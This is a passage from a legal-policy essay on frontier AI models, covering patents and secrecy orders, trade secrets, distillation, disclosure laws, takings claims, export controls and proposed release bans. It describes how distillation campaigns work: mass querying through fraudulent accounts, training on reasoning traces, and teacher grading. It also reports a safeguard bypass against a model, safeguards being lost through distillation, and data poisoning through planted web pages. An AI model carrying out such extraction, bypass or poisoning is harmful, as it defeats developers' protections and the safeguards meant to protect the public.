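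Finally, a secrecy order binds only people under the issuing government's jurisdiction, so a foreign inventor who independently has the same idea can publish it. During the war, an American secrecy order barred the American company National Cash Register from pursuing a patent application in Britain, even though it risked losing its British patent rights if it didn't. The United States has since made agreements with its allies to protect each other's secret applications. FAS lists several agreements within NATO and 15 partner countries, including Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea but not China or Russia.

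No court or agency has tested these rules on a frontier model's weights, so applying them to AI is an inference. Developers can keep weights as trade secrets without filing a patent application, so the Invention Secrecy Act would not cover the part of a model that is most dangerous to release. A secrecy rule for models would have to apply before release, whether or not the developer wanted a patent. That makes the Atomic Energy Act the closer precedent, but Congress passed it when the government controlled nearly all American nuclear research, whereas private companies in several countries now train frontier models.

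## What protects frontier developers from being copied?

Patent law's disclosure rules don't apply to a developer that relies on secrecy instead of patents. A government could still make disclosure a condition of some other protection the developer needs, but only if the government provides that protection. The table lists the main things that stop rivals from copying an American developer's model.

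| Source of protection | What it covers | The state's part | Disclosure in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Some designs and training methods | Grants the right after examination | Full description |
| Copyright | Program code, perhaps weights | Grants the right automatically | Almost none |
| Trade secret law | Weights, training methods, private data | Enforces secrecy against improper taking | None |
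| Terms of service | What customers do with a model's outputs | Enforces a private agreement | None |
| Computer-misuse law | Break-ins and some evasion of access controls | Prosecutes offenders and lets victims sue | None |
| Cost of chips and talent | The ability to train a rival model | No direct part, though export controls raise the cost for some rivals | None |

### Patents and copyright

American courts do not allow patents on abstract ideas, which include mathematical formulas. Developers can patent a technical improvement in how a network works or learns, as Google did with the transformer, but not the mere use of ordinary machine learning in a new setting. For that reason, the Federal Circuit rejected patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and television broadcasts in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025).

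Patents would protect little of a frontier model even where they are available. A claim to one exact set of weights would be nearly worthless, because a rival's own training run would produce different weights. A claim to every model with the same abilities would probably fail, as Amgen's antibody claims did. A new training method is a better candidate, but rivals would learn it from the patent and use it inside their own data centres, where the patent owner could hardly detect it.

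Copyright automatically protects the code that a developer's engineers write. Its protection of weights is less certain, because American law requires a human author and an algorithm sets the weights' values. A developer could argue that its engineers shaped the weights by choosing the data and settings, much as a photographer chooses the angle and the light. But a photographer can roughly predict the picture, while no engineer can predict the value of a particular weight. Even if a court accepted the argument, copyright would stop people from copying the file, but not from independently training a similar model.

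American copyright law requires a little disclosure. Owners of American works must register them before suing for infringement, and to register a program they must deposit part of its source code. The Copyright Office lets them black out trade secrets.

### Secrets, contracts and hacking

Trade secret law suits frontier models much better. Weights and training methods comfortably qualify as trade secrets, according to Tishler's guide for lawyers, *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* (2026). The state provides courts where the owner can sue, and it can prosecute serious thefts.

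The main limit on this protection is reverse engineering, which the Supreme Court accepted as lawful in *Kewanee* and defended more strongly in *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989). Florida had banned using a finished boat hull to make a mould for copies. Bonito, which had sold its unpatented hull for years, sued a competitor under that law. The Court unanimously struck the law down because a state cannot give patent-like protection to an unpatented design already on public sale. It also noted that reverse engineering often leads to new advances.

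*Bonito Boats* limits the states but not Congress, which in 1998 created a ten-year federal right in original hull designs. Owners lose that right if they don't apply to register the design within two years of making it public. Congress can therefore protect something that patent law leaves open to copying, and can set conditions on that protection.

Developers also use contracts to restrict copying. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's terms are similar. Courts enforce such terms only against people who agreed to them. A developer may also struggle to collect damages from a foreign company that signed up under false names.

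The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to enter a computer system without authorisation and lets victims sue. It clearly covers a thief who breaks into a developer's servers and downloads the weights.

### The price of training a rival

Many potential rivals can't afford to compete even where they legally could. Tishler cites a reported cost of more than $2 billion to develop OpenAI's GPT-5. A rival also needs large numbers of advanced chips and people who know how to use them.

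Governments do not grant this kind of exclusivity, but their policies affect it. American export controls can strengthen it by making advanced chips harder for Chinese developers to obtain. California, home to several leading developers, can weaken it by refusing to enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Engineers who move can take their general skills with them, though not their former employer's secrets.

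### How distillation works

Distillation lets a rival avoid some of that cost without seeing the weights. The technique began as a way to make models smaller. In *The Law of Knowledge Distillation*, Lee traces it to the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who trained a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher".

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability. Suppose that after "The doctor prescribed", a teacher gives "antibiotics" 60%, "rest" 25% and "painkillers" 15%. Ordinary training text contains only the word that its author happened to choose. With distillation, the student sees all three probabilities, so it learns more from the same sentence. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to reduce

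loss = −Σ p(w) log q(w)

where p(w) is the teacher's probability for word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers all possible words. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

Customers of a closed model generally get only the finished text, so a distiller sends the teacher many prompts and trains the student on the prompts and answers. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes two further methods. If the teacher reveals its reasoning steps, the distiller can train the student on those too. The distiller can also have the teacher grade the student's answers and use the grades as rewards in training.

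The student model has its own weights and often a different architecture. It will resemble the teacher most closely on the kinds of task the prompts covered.

Developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions, and some distil their competitors' models. Elon Musk admitted in court in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that AI companies generally do this to each other.

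In February 2026 Anthropic reported distillation on a much larger scale, alleging that three Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Tishler, they concentrated on Claude's reasoning, coding and ability to carry out tasks as an agent. Sokhansanj attributes 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, so many may have looked like those of ordinary busy customers.

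The accusations continued in July, when a White House official said Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). In September, three American security agencies warned about Chinese distillation (Kelley 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

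Distillation can be much cheaper than original research, but how much cheaper is hard to know. Tishler contrasts the $2 billion cost of GPT-5 with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI alleges was partly distilled from ChatGPT. This comparison exaggerates the saving because the R1 figure covers only the marginal cost of training compute, while the GPT-5 figure covers all of development.

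### Why lawyers doubt that it is theft

Sokhansanj objects to calling distillation theft, because the distiller never obtains the weights or the source code. Patent law gives developers little protection, since training on a model's answers does not in itself copy a patented method. *From Prompt to Clone* (Philipp, 2026) concludes that distillation is also unlikely to infringe copyright under current American law. The distiller never receives the developer's code, and text that a model writes has no copyright unless a person contributed enough to it.

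Developers have a better argument under trade secret law. Anyone with an account can get answers from the model, so a single answer is not a secret. But a distiller with thousands of false accounts can learn far more than an ordinary customer. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The federal appeals court held that taking so many quotes by machine could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote.

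Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation. Sokhansanj thinks it very unlikely, because *Compulife* concerned a proprietary database and allegations of copied code. His distinction seems sound, since enough quotes will reconstruct part of the database they came from, but 16 million answers do not reconstruct a model's weights. Tishler mentions a theory that would avoid this objection by treating everything the model has learned as the secret. A court that adopted it would come close to protecting an ability, which trade secret law normally leaves rivals free to develop themselves.

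Distillers have also usually broken the terms of service. Tishler regards it as an open question whether that breach turns lawful reverse engineering into improper taking. Proof would also be difficult, because a company accused of distillation could say it was only checking its own model against a competitor's, which also involves sending many prompts and recording the answers. If the distilled model's weights are then published, a start-up might build on them without knowing where the model's abilities came from.

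The law against hacking is more promising, but at present it makes the fraud around a distillation campaign easier to punish than the distillation itself. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not break this law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Sokhansanj infers that an ordinary breach of a developer's terms is generally not enough. A distiller that opens false accounts after the developer has shut it out faces more legal risk. He cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who had used other people's credentials on a public website to get protected records. Lee also stresses how the distiller got access to the teacher model and what limits governed that access.

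### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed at least four responses in 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House) | List foreign distillers publicly; allow export restrictions and sanctions | Committee approved it 43–0 after a session on 22 April |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act (both chambers) | Exempt developers from antitrust law when they share information about threats | Sponsors announced it on 23 July |
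| Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act (Senate) | Expose foreign distillers; allow export restrictions and sanctions | Referred to the Banking Committee on 5 August |
| AI Cyber Defense Act (House) | Have a federal agency write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks | Sponsors announced it in October |

None of them appears to have become law, though the first has gone furthest. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports the committee vote, and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would require about $35 million in spending by 2031. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it.

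The committee amended the bill, but the original text, U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), shows the protection its sponsors wanted. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The definition also requires that the distiller evaded access controls, used false credentials or broke terms that specifically forbid training on outputs. Developers write those terms, so they would partly decide what counts as an attack.

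The bill would have the State Department publish a list of foreign attackers. A government committee would vote on adding those it identified to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The president could also freeze their American assets. The bill mainly targets China and Russia, but its definition of an attacker could include a company from an allied country. It does not cover American companies, so it would not have applied to xAI.

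The bill protects only American-owned models whose key technical information, such as the weights, their owners keep private. A developer that published its weights would lose the protection. That reverses the patent bargain. (The bill's sponsors do not make this comparison.)

The BLADE Act takes much the same approach, according to *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), from Senator Bill Hagerty's office. The antitrust bill would go beyond distillation and also let developers agree to delay or limit the release of high-risk models if they first gave written notice, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office.

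According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, the government can already use the Entity List but had not done so over distillation by October 2026. Meanwhile, developers rely on technical defences. Anthropic, for example, now stops users from changing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes the model's reasoning harder to extract.

### Free-riding and security

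Supporters of these bills make a version of the reward argument for patents. Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, told Johnson that Chinese companies can stay six to twelve months behind American ones for 5% to 10% of the cost (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). He fears they will wait for American companies to exhaust themselves and then overtake them. The campaign group FDD Action (2026) adds that distillation lets China get around export controls on chips.

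The security argument does not depend on who paid for the research. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, cites research suggesting that a distilled model can keep much of the original model's ability but lose some of its safeguards. If the distiller then releases the weights, the original developer cannot restore those safeguards. Hansen argues that a longer lead over China would give American companies time for more thorough safety testing, but the bills don't require companies to use the time that way.

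To counter fraudulent mass access, Sokhansanj wants developers and the government to share information about false accounts, and he supports prosecution where the facts allow it. But he opposes giving developers any new right like intellectual property over their models' outputs. Developers trained their own models on other people's writing, open-source software and published research. If they could stop everyone else from learning from their models, he argues, AI would become still more concentrated in a few companies. Johnson notes that media organisations and artists are suing American developers for training on their work without permission or payment.

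He also doubts that distillation explains much of China's progress, since DeepSeek made the fewest exchanges with Claude but has some of China's most powerful models. This is weak evidence, because the count covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and OpenAI has separately accused DeepSeek of harvesting its outputs. Sokhansanj proposes that a government testing centre measure how much distillation adds to dangerous capabilities, which would help settle the question.

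Maldonado (2026) backs the House bill in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, but asks for changes so that it does not discourage legitimate research. An expert quoted by O'Brien in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* says distillation is hard to spot among the vast number of ordinary requests.

### What the state has to offer

Frontier developers get most of their exclusivity today without disclosing anything. They can do without patents, and the state does not supply their chips or engineers. The state does enforce trade secret and hacking law, and it could in principle withhold that protection from developers who refuse to publish. But this would make the weights of the most capable models easier to steal, which would defeat much of the purpose of controlling those models.

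Congress could more easily attach conditions to legal protection against distillation because developers do not have it yet. It could protect only developers who disclosed specified information, such as safety test results, just as it gave boat builders a new right only if they registered their designs. This proposal is an inference from the patent bargain. The House bill as introduced contains no such exchange. Developers take part in its consultations voluntarily, and officials may not publish developers' confidential information without permission. Sokhansanj, who opposes a new property right, does not discuss trading one for disclosure.

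Its value would depend on how much the protection was worth to developers. Sanctions against foreign distillers may be worth little because, as the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, warns, state-backed companies could treat them as a cost of doing business. The government also has its own reasons to stop hostile states from copying powerful models, whether or not the developer has disclosed anything. The government would therefore find it hard to leave a secretive developer unprotected, and the developer would know that.

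A right to sue any company that distilled a model, including American companies, would give lawmakers more to offer developers in exchange for disclosure. It is also close to the right that Sokhansanj warns against. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the disclosure was worth the loss of competition, which they could reduce by having the right expire quickly and allowing distillation for research.

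## What can governments make developers disclose or stop them releasing?

The European Union and California already make AI developers disclose some information, and New York is due to follow in January 2027. None of their disclosure laws requires developers to publish weights or offers them an exclusive right in return for disclosure. The American and Chinese governments have also begun to claim powers to delay or restrict the release of models.

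### What developers owe, and to whom

| Law | To the public | To officials | To business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Summary of training data | Technical documentation, on request | Documentation for companies that build on the model |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; report on each new frontier model | Serious incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing separate |
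| California AB 2013 | Summary of training data | Nothing separate | Nothing separate |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Serious incidents, on a shorter deadline | Nothing separate |

The European rules require the most disclosure. Article 53 covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the Union, wherever the developer is based. The documentation for officials must describe the model's architecture and size, the training methods and main design choices, where the data came from and how the developer cleaned it, the computing power used, and the test results. This covers much of the training recipe, but officials must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model get a less detailed version, which explains what the model can and cannot do.

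The public gets only the summary of training data. The European Commission's July 2025 template for this summary asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and the websites that supplied most of the text they collected. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers who ignore them, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

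Open-source developers do not have to prepare the documents for officials and customers if they publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They must still provide the public summary and have a policy for respecting copyright, because weights reveal little about the data used to train them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or restricts very large users, so Llama's would probably not qualify.

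A model also loses the relief if it poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The hypothetical model with 70 billion weights, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would fall just under that threshold. Frontier models are well over it, and their developers must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the weights against theft. The Act therefore rewards openness only in models it classes as less dangerous, and saving some paperwork is unlikely to persuade a company to give away weights it could sell access to.

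California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks, including how they protect unreleased weights. With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outsiders took part. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

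New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in early 2026 brought it close to California's law, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

AB 2013, California's other law, also took effect in January 2026 and applies to small developers as well as large ones. It requires a "high-level summary" of where the training data came from, how the developer collected and processed it, how much there is, and whether it includes personal information or other people's intellectual property (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*). The law covers models released since the start of 2022, with exceptions for security, aviation and defence. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries.

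SB 53 and the RAISE Act let developers leave out trade secrets, while AB 2013 does not. Under SB 53, a developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Officials can check these records, but the developer decides first what counts as secret. Kim found that patent applicants obscured their most revealing passages, which suggests that some developers will interpret "trade secret" broadly.

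The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order to discourage states from regulating AI and to seek a federal law that would override state laws, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

### When disclosure takes property

American developers can also challenge a disclosure law under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without compensation. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned pesticides.

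A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States has to register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit data on its effects on health and the environment. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on such data. Under amendments Congress passed in 1978, a rival that wanted to register a similar product could rely on the first company's data and skip the tests. The scheme worked as follows:

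1. For a new active ingredient, the first company had ten years in which nobody else could rely on its data without permission.
2. After that, and until 15 years after the data were submitted, a rival could rely on them if it offered to pay.
3. If the companies could not agree on a price, an arbitrator set one, and courts could hardly ever overturn the decision.
4. Once the 15 years were over, rivals could rely on the data free of charge.

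The law also let the EPA publish most health and safety data, even if the company considered them secret.

The Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law promised when the company submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as secret, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on it, and using or publishing those data would be a taking. It would not be a taking for data submitted before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when Monsanto knew the new terms and accepted them to sell its product. The Court still let the scheme continue, because Monsanto could seek compensation through arbitration and then sue the government for any shortfall.

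This is compulsory licensing of secret data, and it avoided a lot of repeated testing. Judging by how the two products work, it would probably transfer poorly to safety tests of AI models. A rival's pesticide can contain the same chemical as the original, so the original's test results apply to it, but tests of one AI model are imperfect evidence about another. The scheme would make more sense for companies that run copies of the same open-weight model, since they could share the cost of testing it.

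Massachusetts lost a similar case. Its law required tobacco companies to give the state each cigarette brand's ingredients, in order of weight, and allowed officials to publish them if that could reduce health risks. A federal appeals court struck the law down in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, describes this as the only time a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets without compensation.

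The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought publication would destroy a secret's entire value, which automatically makes it a taking. The other concluded that Massachusetts also failed the ordinary test from *Penn Central* (1978), under which courts weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

The Massachusetts tobacco law exposed companies' recipes and gave them no way to be paid, whereas the federal pesticide law in *Monsanto* mostly exposed evidence about safety and did give companies a way to be paid. By that comparison, a law requiring developers to publish safety test results would be easier to defend than one requiring them to publish a training recipe.

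### xAI's case against California

xAI sued California in December 2025 to stop AB 2013. It argued that its choices about which datasets to use, and how, are trade secrets, and that publishing them would destroy their value. Hattingh explains that xAI made this claim in two forms. The bolder one was that the law seizes its property outright. The more conventional one was that the law damages the property so badly that it fails the *Penn Central* test. The company also objected that the law compels speech and is too vague to follow.

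On 4 March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued. According to Musser, xAI had not shown that the items on California's list threatened any actual trade secret. xAI's appeal was still pending in June.

Hattingh had expected xAI to struggle on this point. If the company has invented a clever rule for filtering data, it can tell the public that it filters its data without revealing the rule. He also doubts that xAI could reasonably have expected secrecy. California already requires disclosures about cleaning products, cookware and pesticides, and nobody had a settled expectation about summaries of AI training data because such summaries are new. California's position is weaker for models that were already on the market, since their developers cannot go back and decide not to sell them in the state.

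The parties also dispute whether the public needs the information. xAI doubts that ordinary users would understand it or care. Hattingh replies that researchers and journalists could use it to look for bias, test questions that had leaked into the training data, or sources that an attacker could have tampered with. Musser points out that attackers can read the same summary, and that if they know how a developer collects its data, they can plant a small number of manipulated pages where the developer will find them. Hattingh and Musser are both right, which is a reason to send the more detailed information to regulators or vetted researchers. Hattingh concedes that this might satisfy part of the public interest.

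The ruling settles little about more demanding laws. xAI lost because AB 2013 requires so little disclosure. A law that required enough detail for a competitor to learn something would raise the question the court did not have to answer.

### Writing a disclosure law that survives

Musser offers legislators four suggestions for managing a risk that he thinks nobody can predict precisely. The simplest is to rely less on disclosure. For example, a legislature worried about biased algorithms could set a numerical standard for fairness and leave the training data secret, although he notes that experts disagree about which standard to choose.

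If legislators want disclosure, he suggests that they avoid promising secrecy. The ruling in *Monsanto* depended on such a promise, and developers have less to rely on if the law warns them from the start that officials may publish what they submit. He also recommends a procedure for claiming compensation, such as arbitration, which would make a court less likely to strike down the whole law. Finally, he says governments should be ready to argue that an emergency or a threat to public health justifies disclosure without payment. The public health argument has limits, since Massachusetts had a public health reason and still lost.

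The compensation procedure seems the most useful of the four, but it could be expensive. A pesticide company that shared its data kept its product and recovered part of its testing costs, but a developer whose training methods became public would lose the secret. An arbitrator would also have to set a price for something that no company has openly sold.

Some scholars argue that if the Constitution protects a trade secret, the state cannot make a company surrender it to get a licence, even when the state has refused to promise secrecy. They rely on the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, which limits when a government can demand that people give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit.

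The Supreme Court returned to this question in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which raisin growers objected to handing part of their crop to the government. The government relied on *Monsanto* to argue that the growers had accepted the condition by choosing to sell raisins. The Court disagreed because it regarded a permit to sell a hazardous pesticide as a special benefit that could come with conditions, but selling raisins as ordinary commerce, and the government could not demand part of the crop in return for allowing it.

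No court has decided whether a frontier model is more like a pesticide or a raisin. The case for the pesticide is better if the law covers only models with demonstrated dangerous abilities and asks only about those dangers. A general rule that nobody may sell a chatbot without publishing its training methods looks more like *Horne*. The objection has much less force against a right that a developer can decline while continuing to sell its model, as inventors can decline a patent. (This application to models is an inference from the two cases.)

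### A voluntary review with an unpublished rulebook

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which tells agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners.

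The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have done so without a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a developer can decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. It also warns that storing sensitive details about many models together on government systems would attract hackers.

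The access comes with requirements to maintain confidentiality and protect intellectual property. Under *Monsanto*, such a promise could strengthen a developer's claim to compensation if officials later published what they had learned. But by its own terms the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer would want the promise in a separate agreement.

The administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the policy. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes a narrower exemption, covering only open-weight models made by American companies. Outsiders cannot tell which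 account is correct without the text, which was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

Review before release is the last chance to prevent harm from open weights, whereas a government can still ask for changes to a hosted model after release. Officials have understandable reasons to exempt open models, which have been less capable than the leading closed ones and whose foreign developers could ignore an American review. But an exemption based on present ability should end when an open model reaches the level that makes a closed one "covered". In a related argument, an article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but says their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, as closed developers should.

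*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review is voluntary in name only. It was published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank where Conner works. The paper's main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. At the government's request, the company released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and news reports on 8 July said that the administration had approved a wider launch. No published rule required OpenAI to wait. But two weeks before the GPT-5.6 release, the government had shown what it could do to a developer that refused a request.

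### Eighteen days without Fable

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected security organisations. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on the company's own staff. The company could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

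The dispute was about a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, called the weakness grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including a competitor's, found the same software flaws when the company tested them.

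Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. It also committed to giving officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about serious misuse, and supplying computing power for government research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The commitments partly continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic does not say it made them in exchange for release. Still, the developer agreed to tell the state more and the state lifted its restrictions on the product, which resembles a patent bargain negotiated in private.

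The legal basis for the order was unusual. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, without public notice, that it now needs a licence to export something. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things an export control on a model might cover. Control is easiest to justify for the weights, since they are the technology itself, but they never leave the servers of a company that offers only hosted access. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build, say, a cyberweapon. Control over any use of the model, which Commerce demanded in its letter, is the hardest to justify.

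The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a hosted model is an export. The rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a user who types a question never receives the weights or the code, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. The department could reply that users might distil the model. The essay counters that programmers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet under the same rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export of this kind.

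A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it.

### Weights that are already public

Export controls are harder to apply to open weights because American export rules generally do not cover software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction. According to the Harvard essay, this exception might have helped Anthropic, but it fits a downloadable model much better than one that stayed on the company's servers.

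The United States briefly had a rule specifically on model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, listed the weights of certain advanced closed models as controlled technology. It left out open-weight models. It also left out closed models less capable than the best open one, because controlling those would have withheld little that wasn't already available. Wartime officials had reasoned the same way when they lifted secrecy orders once the enemy had similar technology.

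The government never enforced that rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, and formally withdrew it in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change removed the list entry for weights. To stop a particular export of weights, officials would now probably have to send another individual letter or write a new rule.

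In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but thinks export controls can still work at the right points. One possible point is access to computing power. The same November rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule cannot recall a downloaded model, but it can make it harder to train a successor or to run the model for millions of people.

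In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on AI technology. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, much as American rules do.

Neither government could take back technology that is already public, so the exemptions are sensible. A secrecy order applies before the inventor publishes. The comparable moment for an open-weight model is just before its first release, when a refusal could still keep the weights from becoming public. The exemptions do not show how strictly officials would act at that point.

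### Proposals to block a release

US senators have been drafting a bill that would explicitly let the government block the release of AI models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report on talks between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most capable models would have to design them to prevent catastrophes, and a company whose model was blocked could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government would have and who would run the safety tests.

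A House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order developers to slow or shut down frontier models after a catastrophic incident, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Such an order could work for a hosted model, but it would do little about downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

The table compares the main powers with the secrecy orders that American officials can impose on patent applications.

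| Power | Trigger | Duration | Compensation | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy order | An agency head finds that publishing a patent application would harm national security | One year, renewable without limit | Yes, for proven losses | Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce; courts decide compensation |
| Vetting under Order 14409 | The developer volunteers a model with strong hacking abilities | Up to 30 days before release to partners | None mentioned | None mentioned |
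| "Is informed" letter | Commerce decides that an export needs a licence | Until Commerce lifts it; 18 days for Fable | None provided | Mostly within Commerce; the statute excludes ordinary court review of agency decisions |
| Senate draft | Officials judge a highly capable model unsafe | Not reported | Not reported | Federal court |

Inventors under secrecy orders can seek compensation, which none of the newer American powers is known to offer. The orders can last for decades and inventors rarely prove a loss, but Congress accepted that someone who suffers a loss for the sake of national security may deserve payment. Compensating a large developer for weeks of lost sales could be very expensive, though, and the company might have caused the delay by building weak safeguards. A legislature could reasonably pay only when a restriction proved unjustified or continued after the developer had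 fixed the problem.

The new powers to ban a model's release stop other people from using it, but can leave its developer free to publish a paper about how it works or what tests found. A secrecy order, by contrast, stops an inventor from explaining the invention. For a dangerous model, it is usually better to restrict release than publication, since the weights are more dangerous than the paper.

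A ban on publishing weights might still raise a free speech problem. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing law include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval before showing a film. The Court ruled that the censor must go to court promptly and prove that the film could be banned, and that any restraint in the meantime must be brief.

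A commentary in War on the Rocks proposes similar limits for emergency powers over AI: written findings, strict time limits, a proportionate remedy and review by a judge, with the burden of proof on the government. It also recommends having an expert body test models, separate from the legal power to act on the results. The Fable order had almost none of these safeguards. Officials and the developer disagreed about what a single report showed, and no independent body was responsible for settling the dispute before the models went offline.

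## How could a law make openness a condition of protection?

A law that offered developers protection in return for openness would have to specify what they disclose, to whom and when, and what benefit they get. Patent law sets these terms for inventions, but lawmakers could choose quite different ones for trained models.

### Separate rules for each component

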